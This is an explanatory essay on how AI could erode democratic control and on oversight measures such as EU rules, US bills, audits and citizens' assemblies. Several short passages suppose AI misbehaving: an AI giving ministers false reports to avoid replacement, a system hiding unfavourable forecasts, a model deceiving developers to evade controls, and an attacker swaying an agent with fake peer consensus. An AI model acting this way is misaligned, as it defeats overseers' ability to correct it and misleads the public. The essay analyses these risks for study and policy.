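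Spreading AI widely creates a different danger. Bullock and colleagues borrow Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's argument that freedom survives in a "narrow corridor" where the state and society are each strong enough to check the other. AI could push a country out of the corridor on either side. A "despotic Leviathan" would use AI to watch and control people so closely that they couldn't resist. An "absent Leviathan" would lose its authority to companies or movements with powerful AI of their own. Its citizens could still vote out their government, but the government would decide little.

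### How an advantage becomes power

Even without AI, elected leaders have used lawful powers to make themselves harder to remove. The alliance that won Hungary's 2010 election took two-thirds of the seats with about 53% of the vote, then adopted a new constitution on its own. Future of Life Institute's *How AI Could Help Overthrow Governments*, another interview with Davidson, discusses Hungary and Venezuela as parallels for what AI might do. An AI adviser could help such a leader find loopholes and draft hundreds of small legal changes faster than opponents could read them.

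A government might also hand power to AI because the AI governs well. Lazar and Pascal (2023), in *AGI and Democracy*, expect that if AI became better than people at designing and enforcing rules, people would be strongly tempted to let it set priorities too. They call this an "absent-minded walk" away from democracy. Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that such a handover is necessarily bad, because people can be selfish and incompetent, and an AI that truly served them could increase their effective control over events.

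The disagreement is about whether citizens could take the decisions back. If a city lets an AI set its bus timetable and can return to human planners next month, it has delegated a task but kept control. Lazar and Pascal think people would often fail to use the power to take decisions back, because decades of automation have shown that humans are poor at stepping in at critical moments. That evidence comes from fields such as manufacturing and trading, where operators have seconds or minutes to react. A parliament has months, but must also deal with many other issues in that time.

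The strongest objection is that holding power still requires human consent. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many soldiers were slow to act, and 190 lawmakers got inside and voted down the decree within hours. Judges can also refuse to uphold an order, and officials can leak it or lose the file. AI systems loyal only to one person or group would remove this protection, because they would carry out orders without hesitating. People would first have to agree to install these systems, but they may agree easily, since early requests will usually be for software that saves money.

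Offices are also slow to make use of technology. Bullock and colleagues describe a tax department whose fraud-detection system flagged firms that inspectors confirmed were fake. The department still followed up late and inconsistently because it had no procedure for acting on the system's findings. An AI may therefore have very little power even when it is right. There is historical evidence that leaders can entrench themselves by lawful means, but the claim that AI would make this much easier rests on judgement.

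### Whether rulers would need citizens less

A strike puts more pressure on a government that needs the workers' taxes. If taxes on wages supply 60% of a government's revenue, a strike by half the workforce costs it 30% of its revenue for as long as the strike lasts. If AI has taken over most work and those taxes supply only 10%, the same strike costs the government 5% of its revenue, and it can wait for the strike to end.

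*Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing AI use, compares this future to states such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, which live largely on oil income. It argues that a government that doesn't depend on its citizens' work has less reason to look after them. The paper exaggerates by saying that most people in these countries live in abject poverty, which isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman. But those two countries show that rulers can look after citizens who have no way to remove them.

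Norway is a counterexample. It was already a democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one. Strong institutions can apparently survive a new source of income if they exist before it arrives. This supports the paper's advice to pass an AI tax early, but a government funded mainly by this tax would depend on AI companies much as Saudi Arabia depends on oil. Paying the money directly to citizens would help them financially, but the state would still control the payments.

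Another objection, which Rob Wiblin raised when he interviewed Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud, is that if humans own the AIs, they also receive what the AIs earn, so they needn't become poorer. Duvenaud answered that competition would still erode the owners' control, even if each AI faithfully served its owner. For example, a factory owner who insists on approving every decision would lose customers to one who lets the AI decide at once. Ownership also protects people only while the state enforces it, and somebody who lives entirely on AI dividends couldn't earn back what they lost, as a worker can.

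*How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that humans would keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI even if AIs controlled a large part of the economy. But people can keep formal power after they have lost real power. For example, Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king no longer decides how much it collects or how the money is spent.

The history of the British monarchy gives reason to doubt that citizens would lose control quietly. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I and overthrew James II, and later monarchs gave way with those examples in mind. Citizens who saw their votes matter less might resist just as hard, and they would have a good chance of succeeding as long as the soldiers and police were human. The least tested part of the argument is the claim that rulers would stop needing citizens. No country has replaced most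 of its workers, officials and soldiers with machines, so the argument relies on analogies with oil states and kings.

### Whether correction would come too late

Davidson asks in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* why people couldn't deal with these problems as they emerge. The losing side in an election has a strong reason to expose an AI that helped the winner, and voters have already shown they can turn against the AI industry. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) identifies a related weakness in gradual scenarios, which assume that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. If automation caused mass unemployment and unrest, investors and voters might stop that progress before the loss became permanent.

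Barnett gives the best-developed argument that delay could be fatal, though it is about governments' ability to restrain AI, not citizens' ability to remove governments. The two are connected because if governments can no longer halt a dangerous technology, voters can still elect a party that promises to halt it, but the party will be unable to keep that promise.

Barnett imagines an agreement under which states ban training above a certain amount of computing power and move large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres. This would work only while dangerous models need so many chips that inspectors can find the buildings that hold them. Estimates of algorithmic progress suggest that the computing power needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At the fastest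 rate, it would take about 28 in two years, few enough to fit in a room that inspectors could easily miss.

Barnett thinks 15 developments could close this window, and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. Society's dependence on AI is in the difficult group. Barnett admits that there are no clear points of no return, so a government might learn only afterwards that it had passed one. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early, which is reasonable if early steps impose little burden, as tracking chips may. But a state that monitors every large computer and restricts research also gains power over its citizens, which brings back the risk of despotism on one side of Bullock's corridor.

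The ratings are Barnett's judgements. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) instead uses a model in which governments keep chasing visible crises, so they neglect long-term work and lose the experts who could do it. They then rely more on AI and lose still more expertise as a result. Voting and formal authority survive, but below a certain level of human capacity, governments no longer have the resources to recover. In the simulation, institutions reach that level within 15 to 20 years. Standard safeguards, such as ways to contest an AI's decisions, delay this to between 25 and 35 years but don't prevent it.

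These numbers come from a simulation, not from measurements of any government, and a simpler calculation shows how much depends on the assumptions. Suppose a ministry loses 10% of its remaining experts each year and cannot recover once it has fewer than 30% of its original number. If it hires nobody, it falls below 30% in the twelfth year. If it hires experts equal to 2% of the original staff each year, it does so in the twentieth. But if it hires 4%, its staff levels off at 40%, because

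expert staff in the long run = 4% ÷ 0.10 = 40%

The ministry then never crosses the threshold. A weak safeguard only delays the loss in this example, while one twice as strong prevents it.

Sienicki and Sienicki also argue that delegating decisions, even on a huge scale, isn't permanent disempowerment if people keep the right to decide, a replacement for the system, and institutions able to make the switch. Anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain why each of these would fail.

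### Ten years in an invented country

Calder is an invented democracy of 8 million people. Its parliament has 100 seats and a four-year term, and it can change the constitution with 67 votes. No step in the table breaks Calder's laws.

| Year | What happens | What would have to be true | What could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The government hires a company's AI to draft rules and sort benefit claims | The AI does the work well and costs less than officials | Cancelling the contract while the old staff are still there |
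| 3 | The governing party narrowly wins an election with AI advisers and campaigners | Its AI is better than its rivals', and the effect lasts until people vote | Equal access to AI, or a backlash against its use |
| 4 | After a cyberattack, parliament lets the AI approve payments and direct police patrols | Courts and the public accept that the emergency is real | An expiry date on the new powers |
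| 6 | AI companies pay more tax than workers do, and half the officials have gone | AI replaces labour on a scale no country has seen | Keeping trained staff, and giving citizens a share in the companies |
| 7 | With new district boundaries, the party wins 67 seats on 52% of the vote and changes how judges are chosen | Judges, officials and the party's own members go along | A court ruling, a revolt in the party or mass protest |
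| 11 | The opposition wins the next election but cannot govern without the AI | No other supplier or staff can take over in time | A second supplier, or offices that still practise working by hand |

The last row is set ten years after the first. Calder's citizens have voted out their rulers, so their elections still work, but they may have lost the ability to correct what those rulers built. If 20,000 of Calder's 40,000 officials have left and the state can train 4,000 a year, rebuilding the service will take five years. That is a year longer than the new parliament will sit, and the government must keep paying pensions in the meantime.

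Any of the three versions could explain the new government's trouble, and voters would see much the same thing in each case. The company's chief executive might be using the contract to dictate policy. The AI might be giving ministers false reports to avoid being replaced. Or the company and the AI might both be following the contract, while each minister finds that switching supplier would cause more disruption this year than waiting.

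Some of these steps are much more likely than others. Governments already buy AI for office work, and in Hungary a party has won enough seats to change the constitution with little more than half the vote. The sixth year is the least likely, because it requires an economic change without precedent. An expiry date would make the fourth year far less dangerous, because parliament would have to vote to keep the system running rather than to stop it.

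Long stories like this one can also seem more probable than they are. If each of the six steps had a 70% chance of following the one before, the whole sequence would happen only 12% of the time. The steps aren't independent, though. Losing officials makes the AI harder to remove, which adds to the drift, while a scandal in the third year might reduce it by making voters wary of everything that followed. Calder could also lose democratic control in some other way.

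### Published estimates

Few works on this subject give a probability. The Cognitive Revolution reports Davidson's estimate of a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the next 30 years. He puts the chance of a coup without AI at perhaps 2%. Spread evenly, 10% over 30 years is about 0.35% a year, or 3.5% over a decade. But Davidson thinks the danger is concentrated in the period when AI becomes extremely powerful, so these averages may be a poor guide. The estimate also includes illegal coups and leaves out cases where institutions drift without anyone seizing power.

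In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Davidson guesses that some of the risks described as gradual disempowerment are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong aims. This comparison is with broader dangers than coups, so dividing the 10% by ten would not give the chance of drift. Dung's conclusion about 2100 is much more pessimistic than either figure, but it concerns a different outcome, the disempowerment of humanity as a whole.

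These are all personal judgements about something that has never happened, so no forecaster has a track record on it. Governments could give forecasters better evidence by publishing simple measurements, such as the share of revenue that comes from wages, the number of officials who could still do an AI's work by hand, and the time a ministry needs to change supplier. In Calder, all three would have shown a problem by the sixth year, when the old staff had just left and the constitution was still intact.

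## Democratic oversight of AI in politics

Calder's voters could still change their government, but the new government could not replace the AI it inherited. Democratic oversight is supposed to prevent this. It consists of the means by which citizens and their institutions can see, contest, correct and withdraw power given to an AI system or its owner. Five questions test whether it works:

1. Did someone with the right to do so authorise the system for this use?
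2. Can outsiders see what it did?
3. Can the people it affects contest its action in time to matter?
4. Does a particular person or body answer for the result?
5. Can the public withdraw the power?

### A council that ranks public comments

Suppose 3,000 residents send the council comments on closing Mill Street. The clerk has a language model rank them by "relevance and quality", and the nine councillors receive the top 200 before they vote. The AI largely determines which residents the councillors hear from, even though it has no vote.

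The council may never have authorised the ranking. It might have bought an office assistant two years earlier to draft letters, and an update might have added the ranking feature later. Approving that purchase would not amount to approving the software's use to filter public comments. To pass the test, the council would have to approve the ranking and its criteria before inviting comments.

To see what the system did, residents would need the ranks, the instructions and the model version as well as all 3,000 comments. A resident who knew only her own rank could not see a pattern. Suppose 600 of the comments come from people writing in a second language, and only 10 of these reach the top 200. If they were as relevant as the rest, about 40 should have done so. Only someone with the whole list and some information about the writers could discover this shortfall.

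A resident whose comment was ranked 2,900th could ask the clerk to reread it, but this only helps before the vote. Going to court afterwards may not help much. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the legal standards for giving reasons and for judicial review still assume that officials are human. A judge can ask an official why she set a comment aside, but the reason a language model produces may have nothing to do with how it ranked the comment.

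When something goes wrong, the vendor can blame the council's criteria, the council can blame the vendor's model, and the clerk can say she followed the procedure. Under the Albanian court's principle that a tool cannot change who is responsible, the council would remain answerable. Naming one official who must explain the ranking in public would still help.

The usual safeguard is to have a human check the AI's work. But if each comment takes a minute to read, checking all of them takes 50 hours. A clerk with five hours has six seconds per comment, and will probably just approve the list. She would do better to read a random 150 of the 2,800 comments that the councillors won't see, which takes two and a half hours. If 2% of those 2,800 raise a concern that is missing from the top 200, the chance that she finds at least one is

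1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ = 95%

The check works only if the AI doesn't choose the sample and the clerk can delay the vote.

The council can end the AI's role by switching off the ranking, as long as someone on the staff can still summarise 3,000 comments. Switching it off after the vote would not undo the decision, so the council would also need a rule for reopening decisions.

### The EU's rules

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of distorting people's behaviour by seriously impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies only if the technique also leads people to a decision they would not otherwise have made and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. It has been in force since February 2025, and violations can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide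 turnover, whichever is higher.

The shopkeepers' chatbot that poses as "Anna from number 14" clearly deceives residents, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it changed votes or caused significant harm. The ballot is secret, so nobody can show that a particular resident voted differently because of Anna. It is also unclear whether a changed vote on a street closure counts as significant harm. The regulator could cite persuasion experiments as evidence that such a chatbot changes some votes, but those experiments measured opinions and intentions rather than actual votes.

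The Act permits systems intended to influence elections, referendums or how people vote in them, but classes them as high-risk. Their providers must assess risks, keep logs, document how the system works and design it so that a human can oversee it. Tools that only help organise a campaign, for example by scheduling canvassers, are exempt because voters never see their output. An amendment postponed the start of the providers' duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

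Coverage depends largely on whether a system is "intended" to influence an election or referendum. If the shopkeepers' association adapts a general-purpose model to win a referendum, the model becomes a high-risk system and the association probably takes on the provider's duties. A general assistant that favours one party by accident is not covered, even if it reaches far more voters. The council's ranking system probably isn't covered either, because it affects a vote among councillors, not an election or referendum. Public bodies may have longer to comply. *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, which the law firm Kennedys wrote before the amendment passed, puts their deadline at 2 August 2030.

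The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires each advert to disclose who sponsored it, how much they paid, and whether it targeted particular groups. It also restricts the use of personal data for targeting and bars sponsors from outside the EU in the three months before a vote. Its clearest effect so far is that Google and Meta stopped selling political adverts in the EU. This prevents deceptive campaigns from buying adverts on their platforms, but it also excludes small parties that relied on cheap adverts, and it doesn't affect unpaid posts. It is unclear how the rules would apply to a chatbot that writes a different message for every voter.

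### US state laws on deepfakes

More than half of US states have laws on election deepfakes, which are realistic but fabricated images, recordings or videos. Some of these laws require a label, while others forbid deceptive deepfakes shortly before a vote.

The main objection to laws against deceptive election content is that they restrict speech, and the US Constitution protects even a good deal of false political speech. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two Californian laws. The judge found that the first, which banned deceptive election content, violated freedom of speech. The second required large platforms to block such content, which conflicted with a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. One plaintiff had made a parody advert that cloned Kamala Harris's voice. California would have allowed the parody with a label, but the required label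 would have filled the screen.

A narrower law, such as a state ban on fabricated messages that give the wrong polling date, would have a better chance in court. A judge can check the date within minutes, and the ban would remove nothing of value from political debate.

These laws also mainly deter people whom the authorities can find. Since 2019 it has been a crime in Texas to publish a deepfake video within 30 days of an election in order to harm a candidate or influence the result. The Russia-linked video that falsely accused James Talarico appeared two weeks before the 2026 election, but a propagandist in Russia has no reason to fear such a law the way a campaign manager in Texas does.

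### Three proposals in Congress

In December 2026, members of Congress had three major proposals for regulating frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), none of which was law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws.

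| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test the models | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, with limits on how fast capabilities grow if the regulator sets them |

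Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. According to its sponsors' statement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the act would add civil penalties and an emergency power to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The emergency power would start almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to start.

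Laws of this kind protect elections only indirectly, because they are mainly meant to prevent disasters. California's frontier AI law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, written before the December proposals, found similarly high thresholds in all the US bills it examined, whereas EU rules also count large-scale manipulation. If a chatbot's hidden slant changed the winner of a national election, nobody would die and no property would be damaged, so the event would not meet California's definition.

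An AI with aims of its own might still fall under the incident rules. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the July version of the FRONTIER Act, explains that developers would have to treat certain events as critical safety incidents even if they harmed nobody. These include losing control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to get around controls. Hiding unfavourable forecasts, as the Mill Street traffic system does, might count as an incident if the system's developer were large enough for the Act to apply. The rules would not cover a chatbot that deceived voters on a campaign's instructions, because it would be under control.

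OpenAI's proposal for a federal law, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, has the same gap. It argues that representative government should decide how society manages the risks of frontier AI, but the severe risks it names are cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, AI that improves itself and loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that there is no agreed way to measure several of these, and that a government centre would develop the tests with the companies being tested. It also points out that the proposal does not define "severe risk", the term on which its rules for evaluation, whistleblowers and liability depend. Persuasion, which is not on OpenAI's list, would be easier to measure than most of the risks that are, since researchers have run randomised experiments on it with tens of thousands of people.

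One reason to leave persuasion out, though, is that a regulator limited to deaths, damage and loss of control has less room to police political speech. The Commerce Secretary serves the president, who may be running for re-election. If the secretary could block a model for manipulating voters, an administration that disliked a chatbot's answers about its record could delay the chatbot, and developers might soften the answers to avoid a delay. A law could reduce this danger by giving decisions about manipulation to a body that the president can't dismiss and letting companies appeal quickly to a court.

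### Developers' own rules

A developer can change its rules in a day, so it can respond to a new form of misuse long before a legislature does. OpenAI's usage policies forbid political campaigning, lobbying and election interference, so the shopkeepers' association could not use ChatGPT to campaign, even openly and truthfully. Anthropic relaxed its ban in 2025 and now permits legitimate political work, while still forbidding deception and the targeting of voters. This gives honest campaigners more freedom, but the company has to judge which campaigns are deceptive.

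Neither rule applies to a campaign that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers. A strict ban may therefore restrain honest campaigns more than dishonest ones. A company's usage policy also doesn't stop the company's owner from slanting the model, as the changes to Grok's instructions showed.

Safety frameworks are a separate set of promises about what a model can do, rather than what customers may use it for. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that have published one. A company typically names dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, tests whether its models are approaching it and promises stronger safeguards if they are. The common thresholds concern biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI that replicates on its own and AI that automates AI research.

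Under its first risk framework, OpenAI rated models from low to critical on persuasion, and it rated GPT-4o medium in 2024. In April 2025 it removed persuasion from the categories it tracks, saying it would deal with the risk through its rules for how models behave, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

The evidence on persuasion partly supports this decision. A model's persuasiveness depends partly on its instructions, so testing it before release may reveal little about what a campaign could do with it later. The harm from persuasion also comes from thousands of small effects, which a company may detect more easily by monitoring how people use the model. But a threshold requires the company to measure the capability and act on the result, even if no customer has yet misused the model. Without a threshold, the public has to trust the company to find misuse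 and disclose it.

In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its safety framework. It covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a likely result. The threshold is hard to apply because whether a change in opinion is "substantial" depends on when the election takes place, as most of an AI's effect on opinions can fade within months. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. OpenAI signed the code, so it has promised to assess this risk in Europe, although its own framework no longer tracks it.

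### Labels, provenance and proof of personhood

Provenance is a record of where content came from. A camera or an image generator can attach a cryptographic signature to a file, and editing software can add a record of each change. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches. A screenshot usually removes the record, so some developers also hide a watermark in the image itself. The AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content in a way that software can detect. According to the law firm VdA, an amendment to the Act postponed this requirement to 2 December 2026, so it is too early to judge the requirement's effect.

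Provenance records can show that a photograph of an empty Mill Street is genuine without showing that the photographer took it at six in the morning to suggest that the shops had no customers. Their absence proves little while many cameras and programs still don't record them. If voters come to expect these records, a politician caught on a genuine recording could dismiss it for lacking them. Labelling messages as AI-written doesn't seem to make them less persuasive.

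Proof of personhood addresses fake accounts, not fake content. Schroeder and colleagues propose letting people post anonymously once a service has verified that they are human. For example, the city could check each resident's identity once and issue a digital credential. An online group could then confirm that each account belongs to a resident, and that no resident has more than one account there, without learning who the residents are. The operator of the 60 fake neighbours would have to find 60 residents willing to lend their credentials.

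Some residents would lend their credentials for money. At €20 each, 60 credentials would cost €1,200, which a shopkeepers' association could afford. Schroeder and colleagues also suggest small subscription fees, but these mainly deter huge networks. A €1 fee would cost a network of 200,000 accounts another €200,000, but the 60-account network on Mill Street only another €60. A verified resident could also post whatever an AI wrote.

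The more serious objection concerns people who need anonymity. A council employee who criticises the closure may fear for her job, and a dissident in an authoritarian state may fear prison. A credential protects them only if the issuer can't link it to their posts, which they have to take on trust. Schroeder and colleagues add that millions of people online have no identity documents, that biometric checks endanger privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. They recommend renewing the checks periodically. They consider stronger provenance one of the most promising defences, but not a complete one.

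### Detecting coordination

Platforms can also look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to do this continuously and let outsiders audit the results. Nobody has to rule on whether political claims are true, because this method examines only how accounts behave.

The difficulty is that real campaigners coordinate too. Suppose that Mill Street's online groups have 10,000 accounts, 60 of them fake. A detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts:

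fake accounts flagged = 60 × 0.90 = 54

real accounts flagged = 9,940 × 0.01 ≈ 99

Nearly two-thirds of the flagged accounts belong to real people, perhaps parents who all posted after the same school meeting. A platform that deleted every flagged account would remove more residents' accounts than fake ones. Schroeder and colleagues therefore want companies to disclose flags promptly and give people a way to correct mistakes. Swarms can also learn to imitate the posting patterns of genuine movements, so detectors need constant updating. The researchers suggest testing detectors on simulated platforms full of AI accounts, but a detector that catches simulated swarms may still miss a real one that behaves differently.

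Platforms have little reason to do this well on their own, because fake accounts add to the activity figures that attract advertisers. But a government that required it could enforce the rule selectively against platforms that host its critics. Schroeder and colleagues propose using commercial pressure instead, such as removing noncompliant platforms from app stores and advertising markets. That would protect platforms from some political interference, but it would give more power to the few companies that run those stores and markets.

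Schroeder and colleagues are most cautious about defensive AI, which would respond to a detected swarm with counter-messages. A government could use it to drown out opponents or promote itself before an election. If the Mill Street councillors who favour closure could decide which residents' groups count as a manipulative campaign, they would be overseeing a tool that helps them win. Schroeder and colleagues would allow defensive AI only with independent oversight, public criteria and clear labels on every message.

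### The proposed AI Influence Observatory

When an influence campaign runs on several platforms, each platform sees only part of it. Schroeder and colleagues therefore propose an AI Influence Observatory, a network of universities, non-governmental organisations and international bodies. It would set common standards for evidence, give approved researchers access to data while protecting users' privacy, and publish verified reports of incidents. An impartial international body could investigate severe cross-border cases. The Observatory could not punish anyone, but national regulators could use its reports as evidence.

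The research network, which would be spread over several countries, remains a proposal, so there is no evidence of its effect. Research of this kind can also attract political attacks. Stanford University's Internet Observatory, which tracked election rumours, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and a congressional investigation. An international network would be harder to close, but it would still depend on platforms for data. It would also probably miss 60 accounts in one city unless local journalists could submit evidence in its format.

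### Testing groups of agents

If a city lets residents' AI delegates see one another's positions, testing each delegate alone isn't enough. De Marzo and colleagues warn that after a group of agents has tipped into a shared position, each agent still gives its normal answer when questioned alone, so it would pass a standard safety test. They also point out that an attacker could lead a single agent to take a position it would otherwise reject by showing it a made-up list of peers who all agree.

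An auditor can estimate the danger from one agent's answers, using De Marzo's rule for how conformity (β) and bias (*h*) affect its choice. Suppose that the agent chooses to close Mill Street 60% of the time when it sees its peers evenly split, and 90% of the time when it sees 75% of them in favour. The balance of opinion is 0 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, so the rule gives

β*h* = 0.20 and β(0.5 + *h*) = 1.10

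Subtracting one from the other gives β ≈ 1.8, and then *h* ≈ 0.11. At that level of conformity, a group can get stuck on the opinion it likes less if its bias is below about 0.22, so this group is at risk. By the same model, about 26 committed agents for every 100 ordinary ones would tip it from closure to an open street.

The auditor should then check the estimate on a real group by adding committed agents a few at a time and removing them, as De Marzo and colleagues did. The auditor would have to repeat this test whenever the developer updates the model.

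### Independent audits

Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's AI task force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026. Congress is considering more permanent arrangements. Under another bill, known as GAAIA, the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would oversee private auditors and receive $100 million a year, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

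An auditor that a company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, as investors have learned from accounting scandals. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would require the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, to report every year on whether auditors remain independent of the companies they audit. Government evaluators, as in the SAFE AI Act, would not depend on the company for income, but they would answer to politicians with an interest in the next election. Using both kinds of evaluator would make it harder for either the company or the government to hide a problem.

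Audits for catastrophic risks won't necessarily catch a political slant. To check for one, an auditor would need the system prompts and a record of changes to them, and would have to ask the model matching questions about each party. In the Mill Street case, the auditor could swap the authors' names, or rewrite the same comment in less fluent language, and see whether its rank changed. A small city could share the cost with other councils that use the same product. The audit should happen before the council signs a contract, while it can still choose another system. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues cite research showing that regulators concentrate on AI systems already in use, when their design is hard to change.

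### Citizens' assemblies on AI

Audits can show whether a system follows its criteria, but not whether the public wants those criteria. A citizens' assembly can help find that out. Organisers choose members by lottery so that the group resembles the population in age, education and other respects. The members hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the question over several days and make recommendations.

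Belgium held a citizens' assembly on AI in 2024, in which 60 randomly selected residents met over three weekends and drew up recommendations for the EU. Public input can also change a model directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them. Anthropic then trained a small model on the resulting principles. The model performed about as well as one trained on the company's own principles and showed less bias on a standard test. This was an online consultation rather than an assembly, and Anthropic was free to ignore the result.

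The main weakness of citizens' assemblies is that their recommendations rarely bind anyone, and the organisers choose the question and the experts. Their size also makes them a poor substitute for a vote. Elected politicians can reasonably object that nobody can remove 60 people chosen by lottery if their advice turns out badly.

An assembly would work best if its question is narrow and the council has promised to respond to its decision. Before the Mill Street consultation, 30 residents could decide whether the AI should rank comments at all, and whether it should favour well-written ones or those that raise a new concern. The council would then have to adopt their criteria or explain publicly why not. Because a software update could change the ranking after the assembly ends, the council should also bring some members back each year to review a random sample of the comments the AI ranked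 low.
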